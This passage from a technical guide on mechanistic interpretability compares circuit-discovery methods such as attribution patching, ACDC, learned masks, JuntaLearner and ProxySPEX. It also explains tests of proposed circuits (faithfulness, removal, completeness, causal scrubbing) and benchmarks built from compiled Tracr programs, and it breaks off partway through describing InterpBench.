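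A better estimate can change which components a researcher finds. Head 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, had the seventh-largest true effect in GPT-2, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

The numerator of R is twice the size of the one-step correction, so computing the score also gives the correction. The score is more useful for deciding which components to examine further. For a short list of flagged components, exact patching is the simplest choice, since it takes one run per component and leaves no approximation error.

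Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error, and shifts the estimates for all unmeasured components by that amount. It uses its remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

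A component's errors also recur across prompts of the same task. Learning each component's typical error from calibration prompts cut the error in estimated average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%. However, calibration takes a lot of computation, and the researchers project that it is worthwhile only for analyses of several thousand prompts or more.

### The terms between components

Even a perfect estimate of every single effect would leave out interactions. If an experimenter patches several components at once, the change in M is

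Σ gᵢ·δᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ + higher-order terms

where the last sum runs over all pairs of components. Attribution patching estimates the first sum, and Zhang and Wang's correction adds the second. They leave out the third because measuring it would take a number of calculations that grows with the square of the number of components.

For an OR, the third sum is the whole effect. We can write the output as A + B − AB, with both components at 1 on the clean prompt. The gradients there are 1 − B for A and 1 − A for B, so both are 0. The only nonzero second derivative is the one between A and B, which is −1. Noising both components makes each δ equal to −1, so the term between them is −1 × (−1) × (−1) = −1, which equals the change in the output as it falls from 1 to 0.

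### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points along the path from one activation to the other. If only one component changes, the result approaches its exact effect as the number of points grows, because adding up the gradients along a path gives the total change. But each component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten points per head would take about 25 days of GPU time for one task on Llama-3.1-8B.

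EAP-IG, a version designed to find circuits, moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other, so a few backward passes give scores for every connection. But all the components now move together, which changes what the score means. Suppose A and B rise together from 0 to 1 and the output is A OR B. The gradient with respect to A is 1 − B, which falls from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. For A AND B the gradient is B, which also averages 0.5. Both inputs of both gates receive credit, but the score can't distinguish an AND from an OR. The inputs of an XOR still receive no credit, because the gradient, 1 − 2B, averages 0.

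This advantage doesn't guarantee better circuits. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored circuits by how much damage removing them caused. EAP-IG averaged 0.51, while EAP, which takes the gradient at only one point, averaged 0.56.

### Greedy pruning and learned masks

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, patches connections exactly but tests each only once. In its usual noising form, it works as follows:

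1. Start with the full network and a threshold, and go through the connections from the output back to the input.
2. Replace what passes along one connection with its counterfactual value.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.
4. If the increase is below the threshold, leave the connection at its counterfactual value. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move on to the next connection, and keep all earlier changes in place.

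ACDC takes at least one run per connection for every prompt, and the tests must run in sequence because each depends on earlier decisions. The number of connections grows quickly with model size. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports over 79,000 in Gemma-2-2B when queries, keys and values are counted separately. ACDC also applies its threshold to each step rather than to the total damage, so it can discard a hundred connections that each carry 1% of a signal.

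A learned mask gives every component or connection a number between 0 and 1. At 1 it keeps its normal value, at 0 it takes its counterfactual value, and in between it takes a mixture of the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together, instead of testing connections in sequence, to preserve the behaviour while keeping as few connections as possible. Because many connections change at once, the mask can reflect interactions between them. But the result depends on how heavily the training penalises large circuits, and finding a circuit of a different size normally requires training a new mask.

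### Which searches recover AND, OR and additive connections

Chen and colleagues tested one method of each kind on a tiny transformer in which two heads, A and B, feed an AND, an OR or an addition. EdgePruning is a learned-mask method. With noising, the methods found these inputs:

| Method | AND | OR | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (gradient) | Both | Neither | Both |
| ACDC (greedy) | Both | One | Both |
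| EdgePruning (learned mask) | Both | One | Both |

EAP finds neither input of the OR because it computes each gradient with the other input still active. ACDC discards the first input it tests and then has to keep the second. EdgePruning keeps only one because preserving the output requires one, and a second would only make the circuit larger. Its initial values determine which one it keeps. With denoising, the results in the AND and OR columns are swapped.

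Chen and colleagues combined noising with denoising to recover both inputs of every gate. For ACDC, they added the two increases in KL divergence before applying the threshold, and for EAP, they added the two gradient estimates. For EdgePruning, they trained one mask for noising and another for denoising, then averaged them, because training a single mask on both goals could make the gradients conflict.

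They tested the combined searches in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the greater-than task and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit damaged the behaviour more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, especially with EAP, so the combined circuits are more complete by this measure. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the average number of differences between two runs fell by about 22 with ACDC and 90 with EdgePruning.

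Faithfulness, however, clearly improved only with EAP. With ACDC and EdgePruning, the combined circuits preserved the behaviour about as well as the noising circuits did. This would be expected with OR gates, because keeping one input is enough to preserve the output, even though the other input can still produce it when only the first is removed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that similar faithfulness makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones.

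The sorted connections fit what researchers know about the IOI heads. AND connections usually came from heads with different roles, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head feeding the same induction head, while OR connections mostly came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. But the share of each type depended on the search method, so it doesn't reliably measure how common each gate is in the model.

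### Scoring sets of components

The random subsets that Kramár and colleagues use as a check can also find interactions. Suppose an experimenter noises each component with a probability of one half, and then compares the average effect of the sets that contain A with that of the sets that don't. For the small examples from earlier sections, the results are:

| Output | Effect of noising A alone | Average difference A makes in random sets |
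|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0.5 |
| A OR B | 0 | 0.5 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 0 | 0.5 |
| Code with four shares | 0 | 0.375 |
| A XOR B | −1 | 0 |

Random sets reveal the OR, the majority vote and even the error-correcting code, because some sets contain enough of the other components for A to make a difference. They miss the XOR, where A raises the output in half of the sets and lowers it in the other half.

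The drawback is that each measurement is noisy, because it also includes the effects of the other components in the set. Isolating one component's contribution therefore requires testing many sets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe this kind of sampling but consider that it takes too much computation for models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, JuntaLearner (October 2026), learns which sets are worth testing.

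### JuntaLearner step by step

JuntaLearner gives each attention head a trainable number that controls how likely the head is to enter a set. All the numbers start at 0. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to every number and select the k heads with the highest totals. Repeat this to draw several sets.
2. If pinning is on, choose some of the components downstream of each set and hold them at their clean values.
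3. Noise each set on the same pairs of prompts, and measure the loss in logit difference.
4. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that make the loss larger, and lower the others.
5. When the highest-ranked heads stop changing, or the steps allotted to this set size run out, continue with a smaller k.

Each head is either patched or not, and this choice has no gradient. JuntaLearner therefore runs the model with the hard choice but computes the gradient as if it were gradual. It then ranks the heads by the gradients recorded throughout training rather than by the trained numbers. The optimiser moves all the numbers at similar speeds, so ranking by them could place a head with a small but steady effect as high as one with a large effect.

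Set sizes shrink because large sets are more likely to include both a head and its backup, while small sets make it easier to see which members are responsible. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the default sizes are 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7. A particular pair of heads is about 480 times more likely to occur together in a random set of 142 than in a random set of 7.

Pinning handles backups outside the set. In the rock-throwing example, it would make Billy's rock miss, so that stopping Suzy saves the bottle. But pinning mostly made the circuits worse, and it is off by default for all three models. JuntaLearner therefore normally handles backups by patching them together with the components they replace.

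The method's benefit over testing heads singly is small so far. It scored 0.65 on the removal score, compared with 0.64 for testing heads singly, using default settings that Vaidyanathan and colleagues had chosen based on results from the same five tasks.

They also used a statistical model of their training runs to estimate the benefit of shrinking sets over training on single heads throughout. All nine estimates (three scores in three models) were positive, but none was larger than its standard deviation.

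JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is its speed on a large model. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, it trained in 14 to 16 minutes, while exact single-head patching took 97 minutes. The running time of exact patching grows with the number of heads, while JuntaLearner's depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was 2 to 8 times slower than exact patching.

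### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, solve a different problem with learned masks, the need to train a new mask for every size of circuit. Their method learns one score per component, and the scores define a series of nested circuits like Russian dolls. At each training step, it picks a random size k and gives component i the mask value

σ(sᵢ + c)

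where sᵢ is the component's score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant c, which is the same for all components, makes the mask values sum to k. If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. Each component is then a mixture of its clean and counterfactual values in those proportions, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the behaviour.

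The method is closely related to integrated gradients. At the start all scores are 0, so every component has the same mask value, k divided by the number of components. Varying k therefore moves all the components together from counterfactual to clean. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal those of integrated gradients, apart from a constant. Further training adjusts the scores to suit the sets of components that score highest. Training conventional masks at many sizes took about 50 times as much computation and gave worse results.

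Matryoshka Attribution has the highest average score on a public benchmark for finding circuits, at 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. These scores are easy to misread, because a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score only about 1. Circuits score higher when they prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this accounts for most of the method's lead on this measure.

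In their own comparison, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 0.58 for preserving the behaviour and 0.55 for removing it, while JuntaLearner averaged 0.59 and 0.65. The training goals probably explain much of the difference. Matryoshka Attribution patches everything outside the circuit, so one input of an OR is enough to meet its training goal. JuntaLearner patches the circuit, so its training rewards finding both inputs of an OR but requires only one input of an AND.

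### Finding the interactions themselves

The methods so far return a list of components or connections, without saying which of them interact. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, look for the interactions directly. They developed the method mainly for the words of a prompt, but it works for any parts that one can switch on and off:

1. Choose many random sets of parts to keep, replace the rest, and record the model's output for each set.
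2. Train a cheap substitute, made of many small decision trees, to predict the output from the set.
3. Calculate the interactions in the substitute, and keep the largest.
4. If it improves the predictions, refit the sizes of these interactions to the recorded outputs.

The interactions here are Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of a set T is an average over all possible sets of kept parts, where each output is multiplied by +1 if the kept set contains an even number of T's members and by −1 if it contains an odd number. For two parts, the pair's coefficient is 0.25 for an AND, −0.25 for an OR, 0 for addition and −0.5 for an XOR. Unlike the interactions from noising or denoising, these coefficients don't depend on one starting state, because they average over every combination of kept and replaced parts.

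For a model with n parts, Butler and colleagues tested between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n sets of parts. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that would be about 2,100 to 8,300 sets, fewer than the 10,296 needed to test every pair. Their search can also find combinations of more than two parts. SPEX, the method's predecessor, needed about ten times as many runs for equally accurate results.

This saving assumes that only a few interactions are large. In two of the tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to describe the substitute's predictions. It also assumes that a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among its subsets. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. For the largest interactions, on average over 80% of the subsets formed by removing one member were also among the largest. An XOR breaks this pattern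 because the pair of inputs has a large coefficient while each input alone has a coefficient of zero. Decision trees grow by choosing one useful split at a time, so they may miss an XOR.

Butler and colleagues also applied the method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a test of general knowledge. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. They could remove more heads when they accounted for interactions than when they assumed that the effects add up. However, replacing a random half of the heads at once can push a model far from its normal operation, so any interaction that matters to a conclusion still needs a direct test.

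### Choosing a method

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of the search for a network's smallest circuit are computationally intractable, which means that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. The connections between heads in GPT-2 small number only 9,504, but they have about 10^2861 possible subsets, too many to test. The proof concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to search, but a search that finishes quickly isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

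Sun's response is to score each connection by the effect of removing it alone, instead of making a yes-or-no choice about it. These scores are easy to calculate, but they miss the same things as any other single-component test.

A reasonable order of work is to start with the simplest method that fits the budget and add others when the results call for them:

1. If exact patching of single components is affordable, run it in both directions. For attention heads this is often possible even in models with billions of parameters.
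2. If it isn't, estimate the effects with attribution patching in both directions, patch the highest-ranked components exactly, and use random subsets to check for missed ones.
3. Patch the leading components together. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects, test every combination of up to about ten components, or use ProxySPEX for a larger number.
4. If a layer or other large unit matters but none of its parts seems to, use a method that scores sets. JuntaLearner suits a researcher who wants to disable the behaviour, and Matryoshka Attribution suits one who wants a small circuit that preserves it.

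## How to test a proposed circuit by intervening on it

Every search method returns a list of components or connections, whether or not they form a real mechanism. To check a list, researchers patch the proposed circuit, or everything outside it, and compare the model's output with that of the intact model. They should do this on prompts the search did not use.

In the formulas below, C is the circuit and R is all the other components the experimenter could patch. Y(S) is the average logit difference on clean prompts when the components in S take their counterfactual values, and e(S) = Y(nothing) − Y(S) is their joint noising effect.

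### Faithfulness

The usual starting point is to keep the circuit and patch everything else:

faithfulness = 1 − e(R) / e(all)

The score is 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything patched. A score above 1 means that the circuit's output favors the right answer more strongly than the full model's does, often because the circuit leaves out components that push the output away from that answer.

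Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, Y(R) / Y(nothing), on which the IOI circuit scored 87%, with a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56. But a less complete circuit can score higher. One that left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the other heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference.

Comparing the circuit with random ones also helps. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that the IOI circuit was more faithful than random subnetworks containing 90% of the model's connections. To pass their stricter equivalence test, the circuit and the model must outperform each other about equally often on single prompts. None of the four circuits they took from trained transformers passed. The test depends only on which of the two does better on each prompt, not by how much, so it would reject a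 circuit that was always 0.01 worse than the model and accept one that was far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest.

Some researchers instead denoise the whole circuit in a counterfactual run. This test is easier to pass because the clean values may include information from components outside the circuit.

### Removal

The opposite test patches the circuit and leaves the rest alone:

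removal = e(C) / e(all)

Faithfulness tests and removal tests detect different omissions. Chen and colleagues give the example of an output equal to (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄). The smallest faithful circuit contains A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂. Only the circuit containing all four passes both tests.

A proposed circuit can pass both tests and still be incomplete. Suppose the output is the majority vote of three components and the circuit contains only two of them. Those two produce the right output when the third is patched, and patching them both destroys that output, so the circuit scores 1 on each test even though it omits one of the components.

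Shi and colleagues also test whether any trace of the behaviour remains after removing a circuit. If none remains, the damaged model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the intact model's score. Only the induction circuit passed, out of the four, and passing is weak evidence because the test may have failed to detect a relationship.

### Removing the whole IOI circuit

Removing a circuit can do more damage than removing every component the experimenter could patch. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised groups of heads in GPT-2 small at all token positions, using the same 1,000 prompt pairs as in their single-head tests.

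| Heads patched | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups did not interact, patching all the heads would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual drop is only 3.68, so the interaction is −2.52 after allowing for rounding. While the circuit is intact, patching the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so those heads help the model predict the correct name. When the circuit is already patched, patching them raises the difference by 1.08, so in that case the heads were shifting the output towards the wrong name. Patching all the heads lowered the logit difference less than patching the circuit alone did on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result does not depend on a few unusual prompts.

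These losses give the circuit a removal score of 4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29 and a faithfulness score of 1 − 1.44 / 3.68 = 0.61. The removal score minus the faithfulness score always equals the negative of the interaction between C and R, divided by e(all). Running both tests therefore also measures how strongly the circuit depends on the rest of the model. If the removal score is well below the faithfulness score, the rest of the model can probably replace part of the circuit.

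Shi and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they patched connections rather than heads. For the IOI and greater-than circuits, removing every connection in the model did less damage than removing only the circuit's connections. The pattern disappeared when they set activations to zero. They concluded that removal alone can't show how good a circuit is, especially when the replacement values come from another prompt.

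### Completeness

A complete circuit should behave like the model even after further damage. Wang and colleagues test this by choosing a subset K of the circuit, removing it from both the circuit and the model, and comparing what is left:

incompleteness(K) = |Y(R and K) − Y(K)|

The score should be small for every K. In the majority example, if K is one of the circuit's two components, the model still gets the right answer from the other two, but the circuit has only one left and fails. The test therefore shows that the circuit is missing a component. The whole-circuit knockout is the case where K is all of C, and its score is 1.08.

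The IOI circuit has 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K. Ten random subsets gave small scores, and so did removing each functional group of heads. They also built ten subsets greedily, adding whichever head increased the score most, and found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. Random subsets and functional groups showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete, but the greedy subsets gave similarly bad scores for both circuits.

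Some later papers, including one by Chen and colleagues, instead use "completeness" to mean how much removing the circuit damages the model, because knocking out only a small sample of subsets can give an unreliable answer. A paper may therefore call a circuit complete without testing it under further knockouts.

### Minimality

This test looks for components that the circuit doesn't need. Removing each one from the otherwise complete circuit would wrongly discard both inputs of an OR, so Wang and colleagues look for a set K whose removal makes component v matter:

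minimality(v) = |Y(R, K and v) − Y(R and K)|

If the component is one input of an OR, K would be the other inputs. Every head in the IOI circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original size for some K. This is easy to satisfy, because a researcher who tries many sets will find some effect for almost any head.

Shi and colleagues estimate how much an irrelevant connection typically matters. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added connections, and record how much the output changes, repeating this thousands of times. Some connections in the IOI and greater-than circuits mattered no more than this baseline. They could remove about 20% of the connections from the IOI circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. But they test each connection with the rest of the circuit in place, so some connections that seem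 unnecessary may be inputs to ORs. As they removed more of the IOI circuit, its faithfulness rose and fell instead of steadily declining, partly because some heads make the right answer less likely.

### Specificity

Removing a circuit might destroy a behaviour only because it damages the model in general. *Slaying the Hydra* checks this by applying the same removal to other tasks:

specificity = min(1, removal) − average of max(0, removal on each other task)

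Suppose removing the circuit gives damage scores of 0.9 on the target task and 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2 on four others. The negative score counts as 0 so that an improvement on one task can't hide damage to another. The average damage to the other tasks is then 0.2, and the specificity is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Scores are also capped at 1, so a circuit gets no extra credit for results like the 1.29 above.

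In Qwen3-1.7B, circuits found by the gradient method EAP-IG did as well on removal as those from the best methods in four of five tasks. Their specificity was negative in three tasks, meaning that removing them damaged the other tasks more, on average, than their own. The same heads repeatedly ranked at the top for different tasks.

How specific a circuit appears depends on the other tasks used for comparison. Induction heads belong to the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit and also help a model continue repeated text, so ablating a correct IOI circuit will impair that task too. Low specificity may therefore mean that the tasks share components rather than that the proposed circuit is wrong.

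### How a summary score can reverse the verdict

Many searches rank the components, so researchers can build a circuit of any size from the top-ranked ones and plot faithfulness against size. To compare methods, they reduce each curve to one number. *Slaying the Hydra* compares two such curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One is high even for the smallest circuits, while the other stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the components, then rises above 1.

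| Summary score | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 minus the area between the curve and 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average over sizes on a logarithmic scale, with values capped at 1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Overshooting increases the area under the late curve. The next score penalises overshooting, but the late curve still scores slightly better because failing at sizes below 1% barely affects the score on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, those sizes make up a third of the range, so the early curve scores better.

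Which score to use depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants a short list of heads to study should prefer the early curve, but results below 1% matter little for reproducing the model's behaviour with 10% of its components. Plotting the whole curve covers both purposes, so researchers who do this don't have to choose.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check which components matter but not what they compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests both. A hypothesis about a network implies that many activations are interchangeable, so if the hypothesis is true, swapping them should leave performance unchanged.

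Suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results with an OR, and C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any input at all. The procedure makes all such swaps at once:

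1. Choose a reference input, and work backwards from the output.
2. For each component that the hypothesis calls important, pick a random input on which the proposed feature has the same value as on the current reference input.
3. Compute the component's activation from that input, and apply the same rule to everything the component reads.
4. Take everything that the hypothesis calls irrelevant from random inputs.
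5. Repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average performance with that of the intact model.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On a scale where 100% is the intact model's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels, partial hypotheses recovered 88% and 84%, and the most detailed one recovered 72%. These figures are less impressive than they look because the measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which sets the 0% point at very poor performance. A model that ignored the input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the true rate in the data, would score about 87%. In a two-layer language model, a simple hypothesis about induction heads recovered 35%, and adding several more routes raised this to 86%.

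A false hypothesis can also pass if its errors cancel. Suppose the right answer is the XOR of two random bits, but the network outputs the first bit, and the hypothesis is that it outputs the second. Causal scrubbing then keeps the second bit and randomises the first, so the network's output becomes a coin flip. The network was already right only half the time, so its average accuracy doesn't change and the hypothesis passes.

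| Input | Right answer | Network's answer | Error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after, so the hypothesis scores perfectly although it is about the wrong bit. Comparing the errors on each input reveals the problem. The same thing can happen in a real circuit if a hypothesis omits both a component that helps and one that does equal harm, such as a negative name mover. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whichever details change the hypothesis's score most. No such check can separate two features that always occur together in the data.

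One of the method's creators later wrote that it had mainly contributed negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of anything larger than a toy model. Another researcher replied that an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up well when tested with the method.

### How much the results vary

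Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define such a test: the size of the units, whether to patch components or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether to patch the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. Varying the test changed the IOI circuit's score in these ways:

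| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Patch connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Patch at every token position, not just those the circuit leaves out | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to get the replacement values | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Higher |
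| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |

The version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, with connections at specific positions, gave a median score well over 100%. The 61% calculated above from the whole-circuit knockout is lower than the original 87%, as we would expect for a test that uses values from another prompt at every position. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit with a good average score can be wrong about many individual prompts.

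Some of this variation arises because different replacement values test different things, and only some of them remove the information that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that a set of prompts has no best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation. A report should state all six choices and show how much the results vary across prompts.

Different circuits can also work equally well. In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues reported 75 circuits for copying sequences in five Pythia models. Within each model, they varied only how common the copied tokens were in the training data, and ran each search three times. The circuits had different connections, even when the tokens were similarly common. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared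 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. Removing components confirmed that six of these models used different parts for each rule, and their original tests also detected the difference. So before concluding that a model uses two mechanisms, a researcher should test each circuit on the other circuit's prompts. The study could have missed differences at particular token positions or between features inside a component.

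### Predicting new interventions

Researchers can adjust a circuit until it passes any fixed set of tests. It is harder to pass a test that played no part in building the explanation, so the strongest use of interventions is to predict the effects of new sets of patches and then run them:

1. Turn the explanation into a rule that predicts a number for any set of patches. The simplest rule adds the measured single effects and pairwise interactions.
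2. Write down the test sets, the predictions and the largest acceptable error before running anything.
3. Draw some sets at random, in several sizes.
4. Choose other sets to be hard, such as a group of heads together with its suspected backups, or sets for which a rival explanation predicts a different result.
5. Run them on new prompts, and report the worst error as well as the average.

Random subsets of the IOI circuit suggested that nothing was missing from it, but subsets found by greedy search showed that something was. Tests therefore need to include subsets chosen to expose a circuit's failures. Greedy search picks the subset with the worst result among many, and that result is partly due to chance, so the subset needs to be tested again on fresh prompts.

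An explanation can also predict the effect of changing the prompt. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small rejects whichever name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not explain the increase. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

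Suppose a circuit has ten heads, and the rule uses all their single effects and pairwise interactions. Suppose also that three of the heads form an unnoticed OR, so the rule is wrong only for sets that contain all three. If each head enters a test set with probability one half, an eighth of the sets will contain all three, and the chance that 20 random sets all miss the OR is only 7%. If 59 random sets all match their predictions, the researcher can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

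This limit applies only to sets drawn in the same way. If the three heads could be anywhere among the 144 in GPT-2 small, the chance of finding them depends heavily on the size of the sets:

| Heads in each random set | Sets that contain all three | Chance that 300 sets all miss them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 4,061 | 93% |
| 72 | 1 in 8 | Almost zero |

Patching larger sets can still miss the OR, because patching half the heads may destroy the behaviour and leave nothing for the OR to change. The dependence may also be rare across prompts. If the OR operates on 1% of prompts and patching it there lowers the logit difference by 3.0, the average drop is 0.03, and a sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example. A researcher can make hundreds of successful predictions without detecting a third-order dependence like this, unless they have some reason to patch those three heads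 together on the right kind of prompt.

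## How to test the methods on networks with known mechanisms

A researcher can check each component a method returns, but can't tell how much of the mechanism those components make up without knowing the whole mechanism. The faithfulness and removal tests in the previous section don't settle this, since a circuit with only two of the three inputs to a majority vote passes both. Counting the components a method missed requires a network whose mechanism the researcher already knows, and there are four main ways to get one.

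| Network | Where the answer comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | A researcher writes a program, and a compiler turns it into weights | Few interactions, and weights unlike those of trained networks |
| Network trained to follow a causal graph | Training penalises departures from the graph | Small, with only one task each |
| Hand-built gates | A researcher sets the weights of a few components | Covers only the gates the researcher thought of |
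| Circuit worked out by hand | Researchers study a trained model in detail | The answer may be incomplete |

Suppose the true mechanism has 10 connections and a method returns 12, of which 8 are right. Its recall, the share of true connections it found, is 8/10 = 0.8. Its precision, the share of returned connections that are true, is 8/12 ≈ 0.67. If the method returns a ranking instead of a list, the usual score is again ROC-AUC, now comparing true connections with false ones. All three scores count connections one at a time, so a method can have perfect recall without showing that any connections interact.

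### Programs compiled into transformers

RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation applies a function at each position in a text, as an MLP does. The other selects positions by a rule and averages their values, as an attention head does. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights in six steps:

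1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed blocks.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable.
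6. Write out the weight matrices.

One of their examples calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "xacx", an MLP marks the positions 1, 0, 0, 1, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Because attention and MLP layers must alternate, the compiled model also has an attention layer before the MLP and another MLP after the head, but these do nothing. A method that works should return only the two active components.

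Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled models are zero and that no two features share a direction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that attention in these models is also all-or-nothing, because a yes-or-no rule decides which positions receive attention.

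The programs themselves may be less artificial. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to find a small part of each that was enough to do the task. When a transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data, this part was often a simple program. But such a search tends to drop spare copies, so the result doesn't show how much redundancy the transformer had.

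### The missing interactions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the four-run decomposition to measure how each component interacts with its bypass in 129 Tracr programs from the InterpBench collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was smaller than 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

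Each variable has its own directions and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so patching a component affects only the operations that read its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also reads something else that differs between the two inputs.

For example, suppose a program outputs 1 if a text has more a's than b's, and 0 otherwise. The clean input has three a's and one b, and the counterfactual has one a and three b's. Noising the count of a's changes it from 3 to 1, which equals the clean count of b's, so the output falls from 1 to 0. Denoising it changes it from 1 to 3, which equals the counterfactual count of b's, so the output stays at 0. The noising effect is 1, the denoising effect is 0, and the interaction is 1.

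In about three quarters of the compiled programs, testing components one at a time loses nothing, and noising and denoising give the same scores. But in GPT-2 small, the interaction for head 9.9 was almost as large as its denoising effect, so a high score on compiled programs is weak evidence that a method can handle interactions in trained models.

### Networks trained to follow a causal graph

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits and more realistic weights. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. To make each one, Gupta and colleagues assigned the parts of the program to parts of a new transformer, left some heads spare, and trained the network with three penalties:

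- **Behaviour.** The network pays a penalty for a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
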